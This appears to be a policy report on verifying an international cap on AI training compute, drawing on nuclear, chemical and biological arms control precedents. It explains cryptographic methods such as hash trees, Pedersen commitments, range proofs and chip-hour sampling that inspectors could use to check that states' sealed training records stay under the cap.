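New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The totals were public. In March 2022, Russia had 526 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,474 warheads, and 761 launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

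The governments told each other much more. Twice a year, each declared how many warheads it had in total, how many were on land-based and submarine-launched missiles, and how many were at each base. These figures correspond to the first two rungs of Ruritania's ladder. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the two sides also kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of the items the treaty limited. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could check on site.

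Under New START, the United States and Russia had to notify each other when a missile moved or went into storage. In roughly the first nine years, they exchanged 19,852 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, or about sixty notifications per inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The U.S. State Department (2023) explained that most notifications were meant to help verification, especially in combination with inspections. For example, if Russia had reported that a missile was in storage but inspectors found it on a launcher, they would have known the report was false.

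Each side disclosed how many warheads individual missiles carried during inspections, one base at a time, and did not routinely declare these numbers. Each could make up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. The host stated the number of warheads on each deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The inspections came at short notice, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) describes them as a deterrent.

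The host had to give the whole list before the inspectors chose an entry to check, so it couldn't correct only that entry. If a state had understated the warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one false entry. Twenty checks over two years would have raised that to 88%.

Ruritania could open its run records in the same way. Inspectors would arrive at Strelsau, receive the record of every run there and choose one to examine. But if the site had four runs and one record was false, they would have only a 25% chance of choosing it. A small error also matters less with warheads, because a few more hardly change an arsenal of 1,550, whereas one false run record can hide the entire breach of a per-run cap. Inspectors would do better to examine every run near the cap.

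New START is the main precedent for showing detailed records directly to a rival. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, as saying that the United States and Russia were used to having their deployments "laid bare to the other side". The public saw less, since START I, an earlier treaty between the two countries, classed data from the unique identifiers of some mobile missiles as non-releasable, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty*.

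The United States and Russia stopped exchanging records before the limits expired. Both sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. The United States then withheld its own data. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, but American officials had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence to check that it did.

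For 2024, the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It also thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The department acknowledged that data and inspections would not have removed all doubt. A verifier that could measure a state's computing only from outside would likewise be able to rule out a large breach but not a small one near the cap.

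In September 2025, Russia offered to respect the treaty's limits for one more year, without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States didn't respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials have since called for talks that include China (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*). In late September, with no nuclear arms control treaty in force between the two countries, the Kremlin complained that negotiations with Washington should already have begun (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

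### Nuclear material and the part that goes missing

Much of the world's plutonium and enriched uranium passes through factories as powder or liquid, so inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Plant operators divide their plants into material balance areas, zones where they measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. Operators keep a record of each batch, and the state reports stock changes and regular inventory results to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's books, then weigh, scan or sample some batches.

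The check at the centre of the system is a subtraction:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but the operator measures 594 kg. The 6 kg gap may be plutonium stuck to the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly wrong. A gap of this size is unremarkable, because a 0.5% error in measuring the 2,000 kg received would be 10 kg. But the IAEA considers that a state might be able to make a bomb with 8 kg, and 6 kg is three quarters of that.

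The same percentage error leaves more material unaccounted for at a larger plant. With an error of 1%, a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could have 80 kg unaccounted for, ten times the IAEA's figure of 8 kg, even if none had been stolen. The IAEA therefore also seals containers and films storage areas to help detect whether anyone moved material between inspections. Compute accounts have the same weakness, since an error of a few per cent can hide a whole training run.

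The IAEA keeps the batch reports confidential and publishes yearly conclusions. For some states, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For states that also accept its additional protocol, which requires wider reporting and access, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA introduced the protocol in 1997, after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Even detailed batch records could support a conclusion only about declared material.

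### Chemicals and the trade figures that don't match

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have few peaceful uses. Industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Every year, members declare how much of each Schedule 2 chemical they produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. They declare production and trade for Schedule 3 chemicals.

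Members also declare individual plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. According to the OPCW (2025), states had declared 5,502 plants by the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were subject to inspection. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections that year and gave more attention to the most dangerous chemicals. It visited 39% of the Schedule 1 facilities that were open to inspection, 18% of the Schedule 2 plants and 3% of the rest.

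The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", but after 108 of the 200 inspections they recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Three other inspections went to plants that turned out not to qualify, because the declarations contained errors. So even honest itemised declarations need a lot of correction.

The national totals have a useful feature, which is that two states report the same trade. If Ruritania declares that it exported 100 tonnes of a chemical to its neighbour, the neighbour should declare 100 tonnes of imports from Ruritania. The OPCW compares the two figures, and it calls a large enough difference a transfer discrepancy. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives the results for 2019, which were almost the same as those for 2023:

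| Year of trade | Declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | Above the reporting threshold | Of these, mismatched | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 (71%) | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 (70%) | 89 |

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists many innocent causes of discrepancies. Officials mix up kilograms and tonnes, or litres and kilograms. Some countries read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer declare it in different years. A state may also name as the destination a country that the cargo only passed through.

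Some governments also misapply the convention's reporting threshold. It covers a country's combined trade in a chemical, but they apply it to each trader. In the OPCW's example, the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country 2.6, because each has left out traders individually below the threshold. The same mistake would hide Elphberg's three training runs if each cloud provider compared only its own part with the cap.

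A mismatch between two states' totals shows that at least one is wrong or that the states counted differently. It doesn't show which state erred or which shipment caused the difference, so officials have to check the individual transactions. A state may also reply that it found no error in its data, which can leave the mismatch unexplained. When seven in ten of the larger transfers don't match, a diverted shipment would be hard to notice.

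AI treaty members could use two-sided reporting when a company rents chips abroad. The state hosting the data centre would declare the computing it supplied, and the customer's home state would declare what its companies bought. The two states should compare chip-hours instead of FLOP, so that different assumptions about utilisation couldn't cause a mismatch. They would also need a rule for runs that continued into the new year. No foreign partner would report domestic runs, so this check would miss most training in a country whose companies use their own data centres.

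The chemical treaty also shows the limits of checking what states declare. By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes of declared weapons in the most dangerous category, but it was still questioning whether Syria's declaration was complete. The organisation did not consider itself able to clarify the full extent of Syria's programme until the country's president fled in December 2024.

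### Managed access

Any member of the chemical treaty can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site in another member state where it suspects a breach. The site could be a military base or a factory with trade secrets, so the treaty provides for managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host can remove documents, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also restrict chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present, or limit how many rooms inspectors may enter and let them choose which ones. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

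The restriction on tests would be the most useful for AI. A test that reports only whether a nerve agent is present doesn't reveal the recipe for a company's new pesticide. Similarly, a data centre could run software that reports only whether a job exceeded the cap. Covering a screen would help less, because the code and logs that reveal a company's methods may be the same files that inspectors need as evidence. Some researchers hope to get a yes-or-no answer from records that stay cryptographically sealed.

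Managed access has had little testing in challenge inspections, the situation most like a dispute between AI rivals. The OPCW reports that no member requested one in 2024, although its staff trained for one. Routine visits to chemical plants are much more common, but they are to sites that the states themselves have declared.

### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires no regular declarations and has no inspectorate. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, but the reports aren't legally required. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk while doing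 little to detect violations.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, names commercial confidentiality, biodefence and disputes over export controls among the causes of the failure. He also draws on research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about why some weapons are harder to verify than others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

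Chemical companies also have secrets and still accept inspections, so secrecy alone can't explain the protocol's failure. Inspectors can learn more about compliance from a chemical plant than from a biological one. A military stockpile of nerve agent requires a large amount of material, and a test can identify the chemical. Someone can grow a biological agent from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, so a declared quantity proves little. Under the protocol, companies and governments would therefore have had to expose their secrets in return for weak evidence. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring cheating probably required more access than states considered safe.

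Daley places AI computing between missiles and biology. A training cluster is a large industrial site that visibly needs power and cooling, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

### Objects can wait for an inspector

Inspectors can usually still examine a missile when they arrive, and they can reweigh a container of plutonium if they doubt the first result. But they can't measure a training run again after it ends. The chips are then used for other work, and the run leaves only a model, which its owner can copy or delete, and whatever logs somebody kept. The evidence therefore has to come from records and instruments that were in place during the run.

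Arms control methods therefore apply best to the chips themselves. States could give every chip an identifier, list its location and notify each other when it moves, much as the United States and Russia did with missiles. Inspectors could then choose a rack and compare it with the list, which would show who owns the chips but not how they are used.

Inspectors have sometimes used a physical measurement to determine an object's purpose. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although their first stages were identical. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest that states could address the difficulty of verifying military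 software by using intrusive inspections or by regulating features that outsiders can observe. A cap on training takes the second approach, because chips and electricity are easier to observe than a model's abilities.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement because verification problems might make an AI treaty infeasible even if states agreed on its rules. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also draw on past cooperation. They recommend turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For a compute treaty, this would mean replacing a promise to train responsibly with a claim such as "no run in Ruritania used more than 10^25 FLOP". They also discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These vary in maturity,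 and Shih, Song and colleagues call for more research and testing with governments and industry.

Daley tests the comparison on a specific bargain between the United States and China. Each would declare large training runs in advance, and undeclared or unmonitored large runs would be illegal. Companies would produce tamper-evident records, which a jointly governed body would compare with lists of chips. If the evidence suggested a breach, that body could ask for managed access. The bargain would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it.

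For such a system, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, which means that it must be technically possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He thinks nobody has yet proved that computing can meet this requirement against a hostile state. New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build one, but inspectors who use a log to check the size of a training run may also learn how the laboratory works.

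Timing also matters more for training runs than for warheads. A state that finds a few extra warheads can still demand their removal, but if it discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it may be too late to undo the result. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a rapid procedure for challenges. New START's twice-yearly declarations would be far too slow, since Elphberg's first run took only 58 days.

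The motives behind nuclear treaties also don't automatically carry over to AI. Some of those treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. In AI, a state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. A compute limit also weakens in ways that a warhead limit doesn't. Algorithms improve, and Daley points out that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by doing more computing when it answers questions.

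Even with good instruments, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismology alone did not determine either number. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a hidden training run verification must be able to detect. Opponents could describe any conceivable way to cheat as proof that the treaty was unverifiable, and stricter checks meant to satisfy them would revive fears of spying.

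Daley suggests joint technical tests before negotiators settle their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing and developed ideas that became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the process took two decades. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules, so Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing.

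Countries without leading AI companies could help verify limits on AI training. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a verifier with its own frontier laboratories might favour them or use inspections to spy on their competitors. It recommends that Australia develop verification methods and test them in working data centres, though it acknowledges that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

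## Can records stay sealed while their limits are proved?

Today, Ruritania's ministry could publish one short value calculated from all seven of its run records without showing the records to anyone. If inspectors later asked about a particular run, the ministry could show them that record alone and prove that nobody had changed it since the value was published. Other methods let a state prove that the sum of several numbers is below a limit without revealing the numbers.

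### Fixing the records without showing them

The ministry commits to a record by attaching a long random number to it and hashing the two together. The short value that results is called a commitment. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, and the ministry can't find a different record with the same hash. The random number is necessary because run records are easy to guess. With three sites, 365 possible start dates, 365 end dates and up to 10,000 chips, there are about 4 billion combinations. Without the random number, someone with a laptop could hash them all in under an hour and look for a match.

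A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines many commitments into one. Ruritania hashes its seven records, plus an eighth marked "empty", to get a1 to a8. It then hashes these values in pairs until only one, the root, remains:

b1 = H(a1, a2), b2 = H(a3, a4), b3 = H(a5, a6), b4 = H(a7, a8)

c1 = H(b1, b2), c2 = H(b3, b4)

root = H(c1, c2)

The ministry publishes only the root. Suppose the third record is the Strelsau run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. To open it, the ministry hands over the record, its random number and the values a4, b1 and c2. The inspectors calculate a3 from the record, then b2, c1 and the root, and compare the result with the published root. They learn nothing about the other records, not even whether the eighth is empty. Opening one record in a tree of a million would take only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

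Once a state has published a root, it can't correct only the entry that the inspectors choose. A New START host that had already handed over its list was under the same constraint, but with a root, the inspectors never see the other entries.

### Sealed declarations for North Korea

*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored this approach for limits on warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) applied it to talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the list would give the United States targets if the talks failed. Under the proposed scheme, North Korea's diplomats could bring a single number of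 256 or 512 bits to the first meeting, committing them to a list that they would reveal site by site as the talks progressed.

The tree has a place for every point on a map grid of North Korea, including the empty ones. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, there are 151,200 points, while the country might have only 100 to 200 sites to declare. Each point's coordinates determine its position in the tree, so North Korea can't move an entry later. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it can name the coordinates and ask whether the declaration includes a site there. If it does, the inspectors can wait for a later visit. If the entry is empty, a special inspection follows, so North Korea would take a risk by leaving a site out.

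Each entry also has layers. The first gives the site's type, coordinates and status, and a hash of the second layer, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could reveal the first layer months before the second. The first layer also includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would be more confident if it could pick sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to start with already known sites. A state that chooses the order can leave any false entries until last.

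Ruritania could build a similar tree with an entry for every server on every day. Its 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which makes 456,250 entries a year. If a whistleblower reported secret training at Strelsau on 12 April, inspectors could name the servers and the date, and the ministry would have to open those entries. The servers would have moved on to other work by then, so inspectors could check an entry marked "idle" only if they had a meter reading from that day. Ruritania should also publish a new root every week or so, because waiting until the end of the year would give it months to make up consistent records.

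### Linking the stages of one model

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, extended the idea to records that change. In their scheme, each warhead has a "passport", to which its owner adds a sealed entry whenever the warhead is moved, maintained or dismantled. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows from the old one under the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a plausible time. The other state can't tell which entries belong to the same warhead, or how many warheads there are, until it challenges an entry and the owner opens the link.

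In tests, after more than four minutes of preparation, each proof took about 33 minutes to generate. The proof was 384 bytes long and took less than 25 milliseconds to check. The United States and Russia might each suspect a weakness in the other's hash function, so the system uses an American and a Russian one together and stays secure if either one is secure. Meeting this political requirement accounted for much of the computation. Perry and Zhukov estimate that a hash function designed for such proofs would reduce the computation needed for hashing more than a hundredfold.

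For AI training, each model could have a passport. The record of each stage would contain the hash of the previous stage's record and a running total of FLOP, and a proof would show that the new total was still below the cap. Elphberg's model had three stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, so its total would pass the cap of 10^26 at the third stage, and no valid proof would exist for that stage. The inspectors wouldn't need to know that the three records were connected. Elphberg could still cheat by recording the third stage as the start of a new model, so someone would have to check that models described as new really were new.

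Honest states will sometimes be unable to prove compliance too. Perry and Zhukov give the example of a Russian train that a blizzard delays beyond the permitted time. Russia would mark the entry as an exception and reveal the explanation, and the United States could accept it or ask for consultations. An AI treaty would need a similar procedure for cases such as a developer losing a week's work to a hardware fault and having to repeat it.

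### How many records should inspectors open?

A record can be false when it is sealed, so inspectors have to open some and check them. If 1% of the records in a long list are false, inspectors who open 300 at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. But a state can hide a run with a single false record. If there is one false record among 10,000, opening 300 gives inspectors a 3% chance of finding it, and they would need to open 9,500 to have a 95% chance.

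Sampling by chip-hours works much better. In the earlier example, a state with a million chips did about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which took 2.16 billion chip-hours. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million of those chip-hours. The inspectors pick a chip and an hour at random, and the state must open the record that covers them. Each draw has about a 3.2% chance of landing in the hidden run, so 100 draws have about a 96% chance of hitting it at least once. Splitting the run into a thousand records doesn't help the state, because the pieces still cover the same number of chip-hours.

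| What inspectors draw | What the state is hiding | Draws | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1% of all records | 300 | 95% |
| Records | One record in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Chip-hours | A run of 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 96% |
| Chip-hours | A run of 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 28% |
| Chip-hours | A run of 10^25 FLOP | 930 | 95% |

Inspectors need more draws as the cap falls. With a cap of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the earlier calculation gives after two years of better algorithms, they would need about 3,300 a quarter.

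The list of chip-hours has to come from meters that inspectors trust, not from the sizes the state declares. Suppose the state records the hidden run as a small job of 100,000 chip-hours. If inspectors weighted records by declared size, 100 draws would have only about a 0.5% chance of selecting this one. The declared chip-hours would fall 3.2% short of what the chips could have done, but an account with a 5% margin of error wouldn't reveal the gap. If inspectors instead draw from metered hours, the state has to produce a record for each hour drawn or admit that it has none. The metering could eventually be built into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that attach a verifiable "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it.

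The state should publish the root before the inspectors' hours are drawn, because if it knew the hours in advance, it could keep those records true and falsify the rest. Both sides should then take the draw from a source that neither controls. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests publicly available random number generators for a similar task, choosing which missile silos a state must show to be empty. Letting the hashes decide is riskier. Baker and colleagues discuss a rule under which a state keeps only the data whose hash falls in a certain range, and point out that the state could make tiny changes to the data until it got the hash it wanted.

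If inspectors opened a false record that read "inference, 5,000 chips, 12 April", they would still need evidence that the chips were doing something else. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors would then check whether the weights saved by a random sample of chips matched the training that the owner had recorded. The declared job could also be re-run, and Scher and Thiergart would have the trusted data centre report only whether the results matched.

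If such a test had an independent 50% chance of recognising each false record, 100 draws would have about an 80% chance of exposing the hidden run, instead of 96%. But the test's failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a disguise that gets past the test once may get past it every time, and then no number of draws would be enough.

Sampling by chip-hours also exposes honest developers, because inspectors would nearly always see the largest runs. A legal run of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP uses 2.7% of the state's chip-hours, so inspectors making 100 draws would have about a 94% chance of opening its record. The state could open only some of the fields, or open the record only inside a guarded facility. It could also check the run's size without opening the record at all.

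### Adding numbers that stay hidden

Ordinary hashes are no use for arithmetic, because the hash of 3 and the hash of 4 can't be combined into the hash of 7. A Pedersen commitment allows this. The parties agree on two public numbers, g and h. To commit to a value v, the state picks a random number r and calculates:

C = g^v × h^r

It multiplies in a system where numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the result is a commitment to the sum of their values.

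As a toy example, let g = 2 and h = 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. A commitment to 3 with r = 5 is 2^3 × 3^5 = 1,944, which leaves 12. A commitment to 4 with r = 2 is 2^4 × 3^2 = 144, which leaves 6. Multiplying 12 by 6 gives 72, which leaves 3. A commitment to the sum, 3 + 4 = 7, with r = 5 + 2 = 7 is 2^7 × 3^7 = 279,936, which also leaves 3. Anyone can do the multiplication without knowing that the hidden values were 3 and 4.

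Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the relation between g and h. A state that knew this relation could open the same commitment to more than one value. Secrecy doesn't depend on the relation staying unknown, since for any value there is some r that would give the same commitment. If mathematicians learned to find the relation in 20 years, they could forge openings but couldn't read the values in old declarations. With hash trees, some attacks would threaten secrecy too. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions and replacing old commitments if doubts arise about one of the functions.

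Because exponents wrap around, a state could understate its total. In the toy version, exponents repeat after 11, so a hidden value of 10 acts like −1, and adding it to the list would reduce the total. For every entry, the state therefore has to supply a range proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden value lies between zero and some maximum.

The simplest range proof uses binary digits. To prove that a hidden number is between 0 and 7, the state commits to each of its three binary digits separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1, without revealing which. The verifier then combines the three commitments, giving the digits the weights 4, 2 and 1, and checks that the result equals the original commitment. If it does, the hidden number must be between 0 and 7, because three binary digits can't represent anything outside that range.

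The same tool can prove that a number doesn't exceed a cap. The cap is public, so anyone can calculate a commitment to "cap minus value" from the commitment to the value. The state then proves that this difference isn't negative.

A proof that handles each digit separately gets long. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to compress it, so that doubling the number of digits adds only two elements to the proof. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, used this method to prove that a client's order was within a limit without revealing the amount. With 32 binary digits, a proof was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to check on one rented processor. If a treaty counted in units of 10^20 FLOP, 32 digits would cover totals up to 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

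Bulletproofs also need no trusted setup. Some shorter proofs, including those for the warhead passports, rely on public parameters, and whoever generates these could forge proofs by secretly keeping the numbers used to create them. Rival states could generate the parameters jointly, but choosing a method that doesn't need them is simpler.

### Proving the total and every customer's sum

Suppose a state has three customers who trained models and a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, or 10 in units of 10^25 FLOP.

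| Customer | Runs (hidden) | Sum (hidden) | What the state proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-17 | 2, 3, 1 | 6 | The sum is at most 10 |
| K-22 | 4, 4 | 8 | The sum is at most 10 |
| K-31 | 9 | 9 | The sum is at most 10 |
| All | | 23 | The total is 23 |

The state publishes a commitment to the size of each run, labelled with the customer's pseudonym, and range proofs that none of the sizes is negative. Inspectors multiply K-17's three commitments to get a commitment to the sum of its runs, and the state proves that 10 minus this sum isn't negative. Inspectors then multiply all six commitments to get a commitment to the total, which the state opens. Without learning the size of any run, they now know that the total is 23 and that no customer exceeded the cap, even if all of a customer's runs trained one model.

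If publishing the total would let two large developers work out each other's compute use, the state could keep the total secret and prove only that it was below a national cap. It could also add entries of zero to hide the number of runs.

The pseudonyms still show how many runs each customer made. A state could hide the grouping too by proving that a second list, sorted by customer, contains the same sealed records as the first. Bünz and colleagues describe a short proof of this kind, called a verifiable shuffle.

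The proofs would take negligible storage and computing time. In the earlier example of thirty owners and a hundred large runs, twenty-six owners had totals below the cap. The state would need range proofs for 100 runs and 26 sums. By the formula for Bulletproofs, a single combined proof for up to 128 such numbers takes 1,056 bytes. At the speed Gopalakrishna measured for a combined proof of 16 larger numbers, generating this proof would take less than a second.

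The other four owners exceeded the cap in total, so the state can't make this proof for them, whether they trained one illegal model or several legal ones. It could prove that each of their runs was below the cap, but inspectors would also need to know whether any of the runs were linked. They could learn that from the model passports, or from the four owners' records if the owners opened them. Inspectors could use a missing proof to decide where to look, without treating it as evidence of a violation.

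### When several providers hold the numbers

Elphberg's subsidiaries used three cloud providers, none of which knows the sum of the subsidiaries' runs. The providers could report their figures to a national register, but they might not want a government office or the other providers to know how much they sell to each customer. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private numbers while revealing only the result.

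For a sum, the method is simple. Each provider sold Elphberg 4 units of 10^25 FLOP. It splits its 4 into three random parts that add up to 4, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part for provider 1 | Part for provider 2 | Part for provider 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 11 | −9 | 2 | 4 |
| Provider 2 | −3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Provider 3 | 5 | 7 | −8 | 4 |
| Each provider's subtotal | 13 | 4 | −5 | 12 |

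Each provider adds up the parts in its own column and publishes the subtotal. The subtotals add up to 12, which is above the cap of 10. The parts look random, so no provider learns more about the others than it can infer from the sum. Two providers that worked together could subtract their own figures from the sum to find the third's. A longer calculation could keep the sum hidden and reveal only whether it was above 10.

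The providers could make the range proofs together too. Bünz and colleagues describe a protocol in which several parties produce one short proof that all their hidden values lie in a range, without revealing their values to each other.

These protocols keep each provider's secrets from the others, but a provider can still enter a false number, such as 1 instead of 4. The providers also need the shared codes and ownership checks described earlier to know that their three customers belong to the same owner.

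### How cryptocurrency exchanges prove they are solvent

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem. They want to show that they hold enough coins to repay every customer, without revealing anyone's balance. Mt. Gox, the largest early exchange, collapsed after losing more than $450 million of its customers' money.

The developer Greg Maxwell proposed a hash tree in which every entry also shows an amount. The lowest entries contain the customers' balances, each higher entry contains the sum of the two below it, and the root contains the total the exchange owes. A customer can follow the path from their entry to the root and confirm that the exchange counted their balance. But the path also reveals a neighbouring customer's balance, and the root reveals the size of the business.

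*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) replaced the visible amounts with Pedersen commitments. The exchange publishes a commitment to every customer's balance, with a proof that no balance is negative. Multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to the exchange's total debts. The exchange makes a similar commitment to its coins and proves that the coins cover the debts. Each customer privately receives the random numbers needed to check their own entry, and the check takes less than 10 milliseconds.

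| System | Customers | Size of the proof | Time to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 2 million | About 18 GB | A few hours on one machine |
| Provisions with Bulletproofs (estimate) | 2 million | 62 MB | Not given |
| LPOR | 10 million | 5.11 GB | About 15 minutes |

The last row comes from *LPOR* (2026), which instead publishes a ledger of what the exchange owes so that anyone can add it up. All three systems handle far more entries than an AI treaty would need.

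The customers' checks are what make such a system hard to cheat. If A of an exchange's U customers check their entries at random and F entries are false, Dagher and colleagues calculate that the chance of the exchange escaping detection is at most about:

min[(1 − A/U)^F, (1 − F/U)^A]

These checks would be weaker in an AI treaty. An exchange's customers lose money if it leaves out their balances, so they have a reason to complain, but Elphberg would benefit if its provider left out a forbidden run.

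Honest customers could still catch a different kind of fraud. If inspectors compare records with meters, the state has to attribute the hidden run's 69 million chip-hours to somebody. Suppose a provider with 10,000 customers adds 69,000 chip-hours to the entries of 1,000 of them. If 50 random customers compare their entries with their bills, there is about a 99.5% chance that at least one will notice. If the provider instead adds all 69 million to one entry, the same 50 checks have only a 0.5% chance of finding it, because detection depends on the number of false entries, not their size. That entry could also belong to a government agency or a shell company that would never complain. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the largest customers exist and ask them directly whether their entries are correct.

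A complaint also has to be provable. Dagher and colleagues concede that if a customer disputes a balance, nobody can tell from the proof whether the customer or the exchange is lying, because customers don't want to manage cryptographic keys. A company that rents thousands of chips could manage a key. If the company and its provider both signed every bill, an inspector could settle a dispute by comparing the signed bill with the sealed entry.

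An optional part of Provisions stops two exchanges from claiming the same coins. Each exchange publishes a list of tags calculated from the secret keys to its coins. The tags don't reveal the coins, but a coin claimed by both exchanges has the same tag on both lists. A treaty could adapt this to stop a state from using one innocent job to explain the chip-hours of two clusters, if each job had a reliable key. All exchanges have to make their proofs for the same moment, because otherwise they could move coins from one to another between proofs. Data centres would similarly have to report on the same period.

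### False numbers give valid proofs

All these proofs apply only to the numbers that somebody entered. If Ruritania's ministry records a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as 8 × 10^24, it can still prove that the recorded number is below a cap of 10^25. If it leaves out an eighth run, the proof of its total will be valid for the other seven. Gopalakrishna makes the same point about business data, where a proof ties a statement to the sealed value but not to the system the value came from. Proofs that a program ran correctly don't fix this. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted computer can show that it fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is true.

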